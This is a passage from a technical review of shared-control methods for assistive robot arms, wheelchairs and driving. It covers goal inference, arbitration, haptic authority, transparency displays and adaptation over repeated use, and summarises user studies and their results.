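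Other researchers have kept blending but tried to limit the problem. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) computes the machine's part of the blend so that the result provably meets a safety requirement. The guarantee assumes that the user behaves according to a strategy obtained beforehand, for example in a simulator, which people are least likely to do in an emergency. In *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, the wheelchair combines the user's input with its own earlier, when it chooses the next nearby point to drive to, instead of mixing motor commands.

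Blending is still common despite the criticism. Among 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, Hagenow and colleagues counted 32 that blend inputs and 41 that use optimization, the most common approach. On an open table with one obvious route to each object, the person's and the assistant's commands rarely steer around opposite sides of an obstacle, and averaging them takes little computation.

### Helping before the goal is clear

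Blending has another weakness. When the objects are equally likely to be the user's goal, the machine's confidence is zero, so it contributes nothing, even though moving forward would help the user reach any of them.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, choose the machine's action for the whole belief instead of for the likeliest goal. They treat assistance as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical form for choosing actions when something that matters is hidden, in this case the goal. Solving such a problem exactly takes too much computation, so they approximate:

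expected cost of *a* = Σ *b*(*g*) × *C*(*s*, *a*, *g*)

*C* is the cost of taking action *a* now and then finishing the task as well as possible for goal *g*. The sum covers every goal in the goal set, and the machine picks the action with the lowest total. The name "hindsight optimization" comes from the shortcut in *C*, which assumes the goal will become certain right after this step.

For the tissue and the cup, let the cost be the distance still to go after a step of 10 centimetres, and consider only three directions:

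| Step | Distance left to tissue | Distance left to cup | Expected, *b*(tissue) = 0.5 | Expected, *b*(tissue) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm |
| Towards the tissue | 40.0 cm | 48.2 cm | 44.1 cm | 41.6 cm |
| Towards the cup | 48.2 cm | 40.0 cm | 44.1 cm | 46.5 cm |

When the odds are even, the arm moves straight ahead. It turns towards the tissue once the belief in that goal passes about 0.70. If it could move in any direction, it would turn gradually. The actual method also penalizes departures from the user's command.

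The shortcut assumes the machine is about to learn the goal anyway, so it assigns no value to finding out. The machine will therefore never ask a question or make a move like Gopinath's to get a more revealing input. Javdani and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the user keeps supplying inputs anyway and would probably find deliberate probing frustrating. That seems right for a joystick but less convincing for a sip-and-puff device, which might deliver only one informative signal every few seconds.

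They compared hindsight optimization with blending in a study of ten people, all with some robotics experience. (Hagenow and colleagues found a median of ten participants among studies with more than two.) Each person used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each system. Both systems used the same software to predict the goal. People were significantly faster and gave significantly less input with hindsight optimization.

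Participants tended to prefer blending, even though they knew they had been faster with hindsight optimization. Asked on a seven-point scale whether they would like to use each system, they gave blending 4.9 on average and hindsight optimization 4.1. On a direct comparison, where 1 meant blending and 7 meant hindsight optimization, the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study does not establish that people prefer blending. It is still evidence against the assumption, supported by earlier work, that users will like whatever saves them time. One participant disliked the feeling that the arm had a mind of its own under hindsight optimization.

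The recorded movements suggest why preferences differed. Some of those who liked hindsight optimization had changed their technique, letting the arm move mostly on its own and pushing only to correct its choice of object. People who preferred blending often pushed against hindsight optimization's help, though one of them was still faster with it. Nobody had told the participants how either system worked, and several comments suggested that more practice might change their minds, but three recorded grasps per system are too few to test this.

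Part of hindsight optimization's gain may also come from helping earlier rather than from its mathematics. Blending again measured confidence by distance, so it gave no help at the start of a reach, while hindsight optimization helped from the first moment. The study also did not test whether hindsight optimization would avoid the jug in Trautman's example, because the cost function covered distance but not collisions.

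### Autonomy set by entropy

A more recent method also helps early, and replaces distance with a measure of how uncertain the whole belief is. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, use the *entropy* of the belief, scaled so that it runs from 0 to 1 for any number of goals:

*Ĥ* = −Σ *b*(*g*) × log *b*(*g*) ÷ log *n*

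Here *n* is the number of goals. *Ĥ* is 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The software plans ten short steps ahead and looks for the path with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for straying from the person's commanded position has weight *Ĥ*, and the penalty for distance from the possible goals, each weighted by its probability, has weight 1 − *Ĥ*. Fixed constraints keep the arm away from obstacles and within its speed limits.

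For two goals, entropy is a fairly conservative measure. If their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, *Ĥ* is 0.72, so the machine's weight is only 0.28, compared with 0.6 under the simple gap. The machine's weight reaches 0.71 when the more likely goal has a probability of 0.95.

With six goals, the machine can get most of the weight even when the belief doesn't single out one object. Suppose the belief has ruled out four objects and is evenly split between the other two. *Ĥ* is then 0.39, so the machine gets 0.61 of the weight. Because the cost uses squared distances, the machine pulls the arm towards the point halfway between the two objects. That is fine from a distance, where it resembles the step straight ahead in the table. Close up, the arm would tend to hover between them until the person's next input shifted the belief towards one.

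Twenty people tested the system at Amazon. They used a game controller and a screen with an eye tracker to pick three items in a set order from a box, while the system inferred which of six candidate objects was the target from gaze and joystick movement. Each person did two trials with this system and two with each of two alternatives that rely on distance. One, by Lima and colleagues, weights each possible target by how close it is. The other, by Jabbour and colleagues, leaves the person in full control until the gripper is near the target and then finishes the approach.

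| Average per item | Entropy method | Jabbour and colleagues | Lima and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval time | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
| Path length | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Joystick input (summed) | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |

Compared with the better alternative, the entropy method significantly reduced retrieval time (by 61 percent), path length (by 44 percent) and human input (by 60 percent). The method of Jabbour and colleagues had the advantage of being given the target in advance, but could use that information only at the end. Its average share of control was 0.23, compared with 0.68 for the entropy method, which took an average of 2.6 seconds to reach 90 percent confidence in a target.

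People still did not rate the entropy method significantly higher than the method that left them in charge for longer. Their sense of control averaged 5.65 out of 7 with the entropy method and 5.80 with the other, and reported workload did not differ significantly. As before, a large gain in speed did not clearly increase satisfaction, but this time people showed no sign of resentment.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of entropy, because neither alternative used gaze. Genua and colleagues leave a comparison with and without gaze to future work. The experiment also did not include linear blending or hindsight optimization as alternatives. A fair test of entropy would use the same gaze data and planner in every condition and change only the measure of confidence.

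### Two partners on one steering wheel

All these methods divide control in software, after the person's hand has done its part. In haptic shared control, the motor and the driver divide it at the steering wheel itself. Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, describe a controller that works like a spring:

motor torque = *K* × (desired wheel angle − actual wheel angle)

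*K* is the stiffness of the spring. If *K* is 0.2 newton metres per degree and the driver holds the steering wheel 10 degrees away from the controller's target, the motor pulls with 2 newton metres. The driver can give way or hold on, and the road wheels follow the resulting steering angle. The driver adjusts how control is shared by gripping harder or relaxing, so no formula for *α* is needed.

Eleven people tried this in a driving simulator. They had to follow the centre of a road with 30 obstacles on it. The controller had no information about the obstacles, so the driver had to overpower it to get round each one. The screen was blank except for one-second glimpses that the driver could request. With the controller's help, people kept to the centre at least 30 percent better and needed 29 percent less visual information.

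The difficulty is then choosing the stiffness *K*. A stiff spring steers accurately but is hard to overrule when it is wrong, while a weak one gives little help. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, call this setting the *level of haptic authority*. They found that the designers of fixed systems had given no rationale for it and had apparently tuned the forces by trial and error. A designer could also vary the stiffness, for instance with the machine's belief about the goal, so that the wheel resists less when the machine is unsure. The evidence they reviewed is mostly about short-term performance, with little on whether people come to rely on the guidance too much or lose their skills.

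### Who has the last word

Abbink and colleagues draw from the literature the design guideline that the person always remains in control. With haptic guidance, this means keeping the motor weaker than the driver. Regulators take the same view of lane keeping. United Nations Regulation 79 limits the steering effort needed to override the system to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. The moral reason is Billings's axiom that whoever bears the responsibility must be in command.

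*Flight-envelope protection* is software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, bank and load. Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about whether pilots should be able to override it. In an Airbus with its normal flight-control software working, the limits are hard, so the aircraft will not exceed 2.5 times the force of gravity with the flaps up, however far the pilot pulls the stick. The limits on Boeing's 777 are soft. The control wheel resists past 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who pushes harder can bank further.

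In 1985, a China Airlines 747 fell into a dive over the Pacific. The crew pulled out at about 5 g, which permanently bent the wings, and everyone survived. Defenders of soft limits can argue that a hard limit at 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery. Defenders of hard limits can answer that a limit on bank would probably have kept the aircraft from rolling into the dive, and that a hard limit lets a pilot close to the ground pull the stick all the way back at once, without judging how much load the aircraft can take.

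Two of Trautman's thought experiments apply the dispute to shared control. In one, a driver who has been reading looks up, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. If grabbing the wheel hands over full control, the driver causes the accident that the car was avoiding. In the other, an operator steering a robot through a crowd outside some lifts hears that a lift is coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. A safeguard that ignores unsafe commands overrides the operator and leaves the robot stuck among the people boarding. Trautman's own method would ignore the driver and obey the operator, because it weighs each command against the routes it identifies as possible. But neither person can know beforehand whether the machine will follow their command, which is a serious problem for someone who has half a second to decide whether to rely on it.

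A hard limit is easiest to defend when crossing it would serve none of the goals a person might have. Few pilots want to stall an airliner, for example, so a system that prevents stalls does not need to infer the pilot's goal. It does need reliable sensors, because a false reading can make it override a pilot who is flying well. A driver who steers into the next lane, however, may be making a mistake or avoiding a fallen ladder. The driver is usually better placed to know which, and so should be able to override the machine.

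Letting the stronger push win is a crude way to arrange that. It assumes that people push hard when they are sure, but a startled driver also pushes hard. The user of a sip-and-puff device cannot overpower the arm, so the arm needs a separate stop signal that works regardless of the machine's estimate of the user's goal.

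## How the person reads the machine

A stop signal is useful only to someone who can tell that a robot arm is heading for the wrong object. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) ask for two properties in any automated partner, *observability* and *directability*. Observability means people can see what the partner is doing and what it will do next. Klein and colleagues require directability of any joint activity. Christoffersen and Woods argue that many joint systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate poorly.

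An assistive arm has no goal of its own, so it also has to show the user which goal it has inferred for them. Its movement is often ambiguous and can even mislead. Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, note that a joint limit sometimes forces an arm to move briefly away from the right object, which leaves the user unsure whether it has inferred the right goal.

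### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) showed in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that making a robot's intentions clear can conflict with moving as people expect. Roboticists had long assumed that a robot that did the second would also do the first. *Legible* motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently from the first part of the movement, while *predictable* motion matches what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal.

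Suppose the tissue and the cup are 50 centimetres ahead of the gripper and 10 centimetres apart, with the tissue on the left. Anyone who knows that the arm is fetching the tissue expects it to go straight there. But after 20 centimetres, the gripper is 30.2 centimetres from the tissue and 30.9 from the cup, so an observer who doesn't know the goal has learned very little. If the arm instead moves 20 centimetres at 30 degrees to the left, it is 33.1 centimetres from the tissue and 36.0 from the cup, which gives the observer more evidence that it is going for the tissue.

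Observers expect efficient movement, so the better guess is the goal that the arm has approached more. If each centimetre of difference multiplies the odds by 1.65, the tissue is 58 percent likely to be the goal on the direct path and 81 percent likely on the bent path. The bend adds about 3 centimetres to the trip and looks odd to anyone who already knew the goal.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compared legible and predictable paths in an online test with 432 people. The participants watched videos of a dot, the robot HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earned more points for an earlier correct answer. Legible paths scored 6.75 on average and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The difference was real but accounted for only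 about 2 percent of the variation in scores.

Other participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. The direct path matched better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. How predictable a robot is therefore depends on what a particular person expects of it.

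Exaggeration also stops helping beyond a certain point. In a further experiment, 297 people watched the dot take one of seven paths, from direct to extremely bent. Scores rose up to the middle of the range and then levelled off. Another 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most extreme path were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither object. Exaggeration also doesn't help when the goal is the middle of three objects in a row. The direct path is already the most legible there, because bending away from one neighbour means bending towards the other.

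### Motion that shows the inferred goal

Unlike the observers in those experiments, the user of an assistive arm knows the goal and wants to find out whether the machine has inferred it. The user is also watching a movement that they partly control.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, had the machine choose movements that reveal its estimate, *ĝ*. They measure the legibility of a possible machine action *a* as

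*L*(*a*) = log *P*(*a* | *s*, *ĝ*) − log max *P*(*a* | *s*, *g*)

- *P*(*a* | *s*, *g*) is the noisily rational model applied to the machine's movement, as if a person who wanted *g* had made it.
- The maximum covers every goal except *ĝ*, so the measure compares the estimate with its strongest rival.

*L* is zero when the movement fits a rival as well as it fits the estimate, positive when it fits the estimate better, and negative when it fits a rival better. In the example above, if the first 20 centimetres count as a single step, *L* is 0.33 for the direct path and 1.45 for the bent one.

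The software then picks the action with the highest value of *λ* × *L*(*a*) minus the distance left to *ĝ*, where *λ* sets how much legibility counts. The bend adds 1.12 in legibility but leaves the arm 2.8 centimetres farther from *ĝ*, so between these two paths the arm takes the bend when *λ* is above 2.5. This method recalculates at every step, so it can respond to the user's next push, whereas earlier methods planned a whole legible path in advance. The machine's share of control grows as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the object, and it takes over completely when the user lets go.

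Twenty people tried the method in a simulation, steering a dot towards one of two targets. The targets were about 36 pixels apart and about 550 pixels from the start, so the direct routes to them were almost the same. Each person did five trials at each of three settings of *λ*: 0 (standard shared autonomy), 5 and 10. Halfway through each trial, the system paused and asked whether the robot had understood them and which goal it had inferred. After a separate trial with each setting, they rated that setting out of 10.

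| | Standard | Medium legibility | High legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| User said the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| User named the inferred goal correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With standard assistance, people did little better than a coin toss at naming the inferred goal. Legible motion helped them identify it and significantly reduced how hard they pushed the stick. Raising legibility from medium to high did not significantly improve understanding or reduce effort further. Some participants found the high setting too assertive and preferred the medium one, although its motion was slightly less clear.

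Next, 15 people used a real six-jointed arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. With legible motion, average effort on the controls fell by 27 percent, while the time per reach rose by 12 percent, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. If effort here means the average strength of the push, as in the simulation, total effort per reach fell by only about 18 percent. Ratings of intuitiveness rose from 5.08 to 8.25. The lower effort fits the idea that people pushed less because they saw that the arm had inferred their target. The study doesn't show this directly because, partly for safety, Liu and colleagues did not stop the arm midway to ask questions.

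Spending just over a second more on each reach seems worthwhile for someone who tires easily. But both layouts were close to the worst case for direct motion, and there would be less to gain on a table with well-spaced objects. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tested scenes with many candidate goals or with one object behind another.

A bigger gap is that they did not test cases where the machine was confident but wrong about the user's goal. The users knew their own goals, so anyone who assumed they had been understood would name the inferred goal correctly whenever the inference was right. Only trials with wrong inferences can show whether users were reading the arm's motion or were just reassured by it. If a user wants the tissue, a bold swing towards the cup should alert them to the mistake sooner than an ambiguous drift would. But the machine also has more control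 when it is confident, so Liu and colleagues warn that the mistake could become harder to ignore.

### Resistance and pull

An arm can also convey the estimate by how readily it responds. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, make it easiest to move in the direction the machine favours. While confidence is below a threshold, the software adds resistance in proportion to

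*d*₁ − *d*₂ × cos *θ*

Here *θ* is the angle between the user's push and the machine's preferred direction, *d*₁ is a constant, and *d*₂ grows with confidence. If *d*₁ is 2, as in the study, and *d*₂ is 1, the resistance is 1 for a push in the preferred direction, 2 for a push at right angles to it and 3 for a push in the opposite direction. Above the threshold, the minus sign becomes a plus and the resistance becomes an active pull, which is strongest when the user pushes in the preferred direction.

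Oddly, the formula restarts *d*₂ from zero just above the threshold, so the cue about direction fades at the moment the machine's confidence becomes high enough for it to pull.

Twelve people, nine of them with a robotics background, used this guidance field to grasp stationery from a desk. Each did 36 trials, divided among the guidance field, ordinary shared autonomy and no assistance. In many trials, a sound cued them to switch to another object partway through, and sometimes to switch back. The guidance field made them significantly faster. It also reduced disagreement, which Chen and colleagues measured as the difference in direction between the person's commands and the machine's. Compared with no assistance, ordinary shared autonomy did not reduce disagreement, and it increased it when people switched back and forth. Ten of the twelve preferred the guidance field.

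This channel is attractive because users can keep their eyes on the arm, though Chen and colleagues did not measure attention. Only one group of trials used a haptic controller, which pushes back against the hand. The others used an ordinary game controller, so people could only see the arm become sluggish or brisk.

The guidance field also moves the arm, so communication and assistance are hard to separate. Disagreement may have fallen because people understood the machine better, or because going along with it was less work. Going along is fine when the machine's estimate is right.

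### Screens, voices, headsets and wristbands

Naming the inferred goal outright is simpler. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, kept the inference and the control rules the same and varied only what 25 people saw or heard while they steered a robot arm:

- a box on a screen around the likeliest object
- boxes around all the candidate objects, with a confidence score for each
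- a voice that named the likeliest object whenever the estimate changed
- a voice that read out every object with a confidence above 40 percent, with its score

With all four types of feedback, the machine's estimate matched the user's goal for significantly more of the time than with no feedback, and it switched between goals less often. There was no significant difference among the four. The feedback went only to the person, and the inference software was unchanged. The estimate improved because people who knew it steered in ways that made it right sooner and kept it right.

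The participants' favourites depended on the task. One task was to put bottles and condiments on two shelves, and the other was to pick three of six items in a cluttered space for recycling.

| Preferred version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Box around one object | 24% | 48% |
| Boxes and scores for all objects | 52% | 16% |
| Voice, changes only | 12% | 16% |
| Voice with confidence scores | 0% | 8% |
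| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| No assistance | 4% | 8% |

One participant liked seeing the scores while shelving but never looked at them while sorting. Trust rose significantly only with the single box in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7.

Speech took up users' attention because they couldn't choose when to listen. When the estimate kept changing, the longer announcements piled up, and one participant found them so distracting that it was impossible to concentrate on the task. A few people preferred the short announcements because they could keep looking at the objects instead of the screen. The participants came from a university campus, and Belsare and colleagues say the designs still need testing with people who have motor impairments.

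A display doesn't help a user who is looking elsewhere. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which ten people steered a robot arm while playing a game on a screen at right angles to it, so they couldn't watch both at once. An augmented-reality headset drew the arm's possible paths in the air and made the more likely ones more vivid. A wristband squeezed and vibrated when the likely goals began to require different movements. Its vibrations also suggested which way to push next, such as up or down, to reveal the most about the user's goal.

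The headset alone did not significantly reduce the time people spent steering, compared with an ordinary screen that showed the same belief and printed alerts. The wristband raised people's game scores, with or without the headset. The two together required the least steering and gave the machine the most confidence in the right goal per second of steering. Several participants disliked wearing the headset for long, which may have weakened its results. Mullen and colleagues suggest that a well-placed screen with a wristband might work about as well.

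Augmented reality can also show what the machine is doing at a lower level. *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026) displayed the normally hidden point towards which the controller was pulling the arm. The distance between that point and the arm indicates how much force the arm will apply. Seventeen people finished lifting tasks 24 percent faster with the display, but it made no difference when they only had to slide an object. The display helped with lifting because that task depends on force, and too weak a grip drops the object.

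### Mode displays

A mode display names the state the automation is in. In an airliner, a row of short labels above the main flight instruments shows what is controlling the speed, the heading and the altitude. The row also shows part of what the automation will do next by listing the armed modes, which will take over when some condition is met. The labels don't show an estimate of the pilot's goal, because an ordinary autopilot doesn't make one and only follows the targets the crew has entered.

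The labels take up little space and make no noise, but they work only if pilots look at them. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight. The pilots watched speed, altitude and other basic readings far more than the mode labels, and often missed changes the automation made by itself. Sometimes they looked at a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft. Such mode confusion has contributed to accidents.

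A small light could show whether the robot arm is following the joystick, assisting or grasping. The arm could still be heading for the wrong object while assisting, so the display would also have to name the goal.

What a display should show, and when, depends on the work. Barnes and colleagues recommend that displays for planning show outcomes, and that displays used during an operation show the situation at a glance. In a self-driving car, they advise against displays that suggest immediate action, because the driver may intervene wrongly or too slowly. It is better to warn the driver of pedestrians or heavy traffic ahead and leave split-second responses to the automation.

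### Reasons and forecasts

Someone who has to accept or reject a machine's plan may need to know more than what it is aiming for. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what to show, called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency. Barnes and colleagues summarise its three levels:

1. the machine's current actions and plans
2. the reasoning behind them
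3. the outcomes it predicts, often with how uncertain they are

If the inbox agent proposes to decline an invitation, level 1 is the draft refusal, level 2 is the clash with another meeting, and level 3 is how likely the organiser is to offer another date.

Mercado and colleagues tested the model with simulated missions to defend a base with unmanned vehicles. In each of 24 scenarios, the software offered two plans and recommended plan A. Plan A was the better choice in 63 percent of cases and plan B in the rest, so the experiment could distinguish good judgement from mere compliance.

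People made better choices as the display added levels. When it gave reasons, or reasons and forecasts, they were less likely to accept a bad recommendation or reject a good one. The extra information did not increase their workload or slow them down. In a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, showing the uncertainty of the forecasts as well improved decisions further, mainly by helping people reject bad recommendations. It did not increase their trust in the software, which is reasonable because the software was often wrong.

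The results were less clear when a small robot accompanied an infantry squad. Giving the robot's reasons increased trust and giving its forecasts improved people's grasp of the situation, but giving its uncertainty brought no added benefit. Wright and colleagues found that short explanations made people in a simulated convoy less likely to follow bad advice, while superfluous information worsened their performance.

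Barnes and colleagues point out a limitation of the tests of the model, which treated each decision as isolated and static. A person comparing two plans can read the machine's reasons before choosing, but the user of the robot arm is steering, and the gripper may reach the cup before they have read why the machine favours it.

### Whether more transparency helps

Showing people the inferred goal helped in almost every comparison where they could not otherwise tell what it was. The evidence for showing more is mixed. People chose better between plans when they saw reasons and forecasts, and more information also helped the operators in Tatasciore and colleagues' study. But confidence scores for every object did not improve alignment in Belsare and colleagues' study, and very exaggerated motion confused people watching the moving dot in Dragan and Srinivasa's study.

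These results are compatible if information helps only when it could change what the person does next and the person has time to take it in. A user who would let go of the joystick whether *b*(tissue) is 0.85 or 0.95 gains nothing from knowing which it is, but learning that it is only 0.55 is a reason to keep steering. A busy user might get all the information they can use from a box around the most likely object, drawn solid when the belief is strong and dashed when it is weak. Belsare and colleagues did not test a version between the single box and the full set of scores.

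Users' trust is a poor measure of how well a display works. A display that reveals a doubtful estimate should lower the user's trust in that estimate, and a persuasive display of a wrong estimate does harm. If the machine is usually right during a study, any reassuring signal can look good.

There is still a case for showing the full list of candidates, at least on request. Suppose the user wants the book, which isn't in the goal set. A single box that jumps between the tissue and the cup looks like ordinary uncertainty, so the user will probably keep pushing towards the book, hoping the machine will eventually identify it as the goal. If the screen shows a box around every candidate and none around the book, the user can see that more pushing won't help and can switch the assistance off.

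## Learning about each other over repeated use

Switching off the assistance lets the user get the book this time, but if the machine keeps no record of what happened, the next attempt will start just as badly. A machine that learns between sessions could add the book to its goal set. The user can learn too, for example that the arm's assistance works for cups but not for books.

This is different from inferring a goal. During one reach, the machine updates its belief about what the person wants, and that belief loses its value when the task ends. Between sessions, the machine can improve the parts of the calculation that a designer would otherwise set by hand:

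| What the machine learns | What it improves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring tasks | The goal set | The user opens the fridge every morning |
| Habits | The starting belief | The user usually has tea at four |
| Skill with the controls | *β*, the consistency of the person's inputs | The user has a tremor, so each push is weaker evidence |
| Preferences | *Q*, the value of each input | The user goes round the laptop even when in a hurry |
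| Changes of mind | The chance that the goal has switched | The user often breaks off to answer the phone |

*AI-Assisted Human Teamwork* (Seo, 2024) outlines a method that uses recordings of past teamwork to estimate how people act on each intent and how their intents change during a task. Seo designed it for coaching human teams, but an assistive arm needs the same two estimates.

The person builds a working model of what the machine can help with, when it takes over and how hard they have to push to overrule it. People keep adjusting to the machine as this model improves, but Hoffman and colleagues point out that most systems don't adjust in turn.

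### Demonstrations and corrections

The simplest way to teach a machine is to do the task while it records. It can then copy the person's actions or infer which preferences would explain them. Copying takes fewer assumptions, but a copied route stops working once someone moves the laptop. A machine that has inferred "keep away from the laptop" can plan a new route. Inferring an objective from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. It often uses the noisily rational model described earlier, but to infer preferences instead of the goal. One demonstration usually fits several explanations, since a user who steers left of the laptop may be avoiding the laptop or the lamp to its right.

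A user close enough to touch the arm can also correct it by hand. Many robots treat a push as a disturbance. They give way and then return to the planned path, so the user has to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey and others treated the push as information about what the person wants. In simplified form, the update is:

new weight = old weight + *η* × (planned amount − corrected amount)

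The weight sets how strongly the planner avoids something, such as time spent above the laptop, and *η* sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose the planned path keeps the cup above the laptop for 3 seconds, the push changes that to 1 second, and *η* is 0.5. The weight rises by 1, and the robot uses the new weight to replan the rest of the movement. Ten people corrected a robot arm in tasks of this kind, one of which involved a laptop. They used less effort and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their pushes than when it only gave way to them.

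Pushes are imprecise. A push away from the laptop may also lift the cup, and the robot learns that the user likes the cup held high. In a 2018 follow-up, the same group had the robot change only one weight per push, the one the person most probably meant to correct. People taught the robot better this way, especially when they had several things to correct. Neither version can learn about anything the robot doesn't measure.

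### Help that grows with repetition

Someone who steers by joystick because they can't reach the arm can't push it either. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, use the ordinary joystick commands as the lesson, on the grounds that people repeat the tasks that matter to them. Their system has no list of goals and works in four steps:

1. While the user steers, a neural network turns the recent positions and commands into an estimate of the task, based on earlier sessions.
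2. A second network predicts what this user would do next in that task, and the machine adopts the prediction as its own action.
3. A third network judges how much the current behaviour resembles anything on record. Its output sets the machine's share of control, so the user gets control back when the task looks new.
4. After the session, the system adds the new recording to its data and retrains all three networks.

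The third network also needs examples of unfamiliar behaviour, which the software makes by distorting real recordings.

Ten people without disabilities tried the system on a real robot arm. With two objects it already had data on, the system reduced their effort about as much as a Bayesian system that had the objects' locations. They then reached for a cup and opened a drawer, both new to the system, nine times each, and the system retrained after every three attempts. At first people had to steer the whole way. After six repetitions, they spent significantly less of the drawer task steering than they did without help. Learning the new tasks did not noticeably worsen the system's help with the old ones.

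The Bayesian system shows what happens without such learning. Its goal set contained only a notepad and some tape, so when a user steered towards the drawer, the system inferred with high confidence that they wanted the notepad. The user and the machine kept pulling against each other until the arm was stuck.

In a second study, ten other people used the arm to drop a lemon into a pan, pour soup and stir. On familiar tasks, they steered less and worked against the arm less than with CASA, a rival system that also learns from demonstrations. On unfamiliar tasks, CASA slowed people down because it misidentified their task as one it had learned. To save time, the researchers trained both systems on expert demonstrations, so the study tests how well the systems recognise a task, not how quickly they learn from their own users. The researchers also ran a pilot with a disabled adult who regularly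 uses a wheelchair-mounted arm.

Performance may suffer as the number of tasks grows. In simulations, accuracy held steady up to 20 goals, but performance fell as the machine learned up to eight kitchen skills, and most kitchens require more than eight. Pushing a bowl and stabbing a piece of fruit are easy to confuse because they take the arm through similar positions.

Jonnavittula and colleagues also prove a limit on how far wrong the system can go. Suppose the arm has learned to fetch the cup, and the user now wants a spoon 10 centimetres to its right. The machine is convinced that the goal is the cup, and its share of control has a ceiling of 0.6. If each partner's command shrinks in proportion to the distance left, the arm stops where the two cancel out:

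0.6 × distance to cup = 0.4 × distance to spoon

That point is 4 centimetres from the cup and 6 from the spoon. In general, the remaining error is at most the ceiling times the distance between the two objects. A real user would push harder than this model assumes, so the arm would probably end up closer to the spoon. If the spoon were across the table, the user's commands would not match those the machine had learned, and it would hand back control. The problem therefore arises with small changes to a routine, such as reaching for a spoon next to the usual cup.

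Further learning also becomes harder once the assistance works well. When the arm does most of the work, the user gives few commands, so the machine has little evidence of any change in their preferences.

### How readily people change strategy

So far, the machine has adapted to the person. In mutual adaptation, the person also adapts to the machine, and the machine can plan for that. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) gives the example of a person and the robot HERB carrying a table through a door. The job goes better if HERB faces the door, because its sensor points forwards, but a newcomer may start turning the table the other way.

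Their *bounded-memory adaptation model* assumes that the person is following one strategy and sees from the robot's recent moves that the robot is following another. At each step, the person switches to the robot's strategy with a fixed probability, called the person's *adaptability*. "Bounded memory" means that the person reacts only to the last few steps, three in the main experiment.

The robot has to estimate each person's adaptability, the chance that they will switch strategies, as they work together. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so its average estimate is 50 percent. If the person refuses to switch once, the value 1 is ruled out and the low values gain weight, which lowers the estimate to 25 percent. A second refusal lowers it to 17 percent. At some point, the robot is likely to lose more than it gains by holding out for the better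 strategy, and it adopts the person's strategy instead.

In an online experiment, 69 people who had initially preferred the worse strategy chose turns by clicking buttons and watched videos of the result. Of those who worked with the adaptive robot, 57 percent ended up with HERB facing the door, compared with 26 percent of those whose robot had trained to follow their preference. A robot that never gave way always got its strategy, since the table didn't move until both turned it the same way, but people rated it less trustworthy.

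Shared control removes that deadlock because only the machine's output moves an assistive arm. A machine rewarded only for reaching the better goal could therefore ignore the joystick, so *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) added a penalty for disagreeing with the user. The study's 51 participants used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. The experimenters asked each person which bottle they wanted to take first, then programmed the robot to treat the other one as better. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32, so about three steps cancelled the better bottle's advantage.

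By the last of three trials, 9 of the 16 people with the adaptive robot were steering to the robot's bottle. With a robot that followed the user's preference, 15 of 17 people kept to their own bottle throughout. Trust in the adaptive robot was not significantly lower than trust in the robot that followed the user, and it was higher than trust in a robot that always went to its own bottle.

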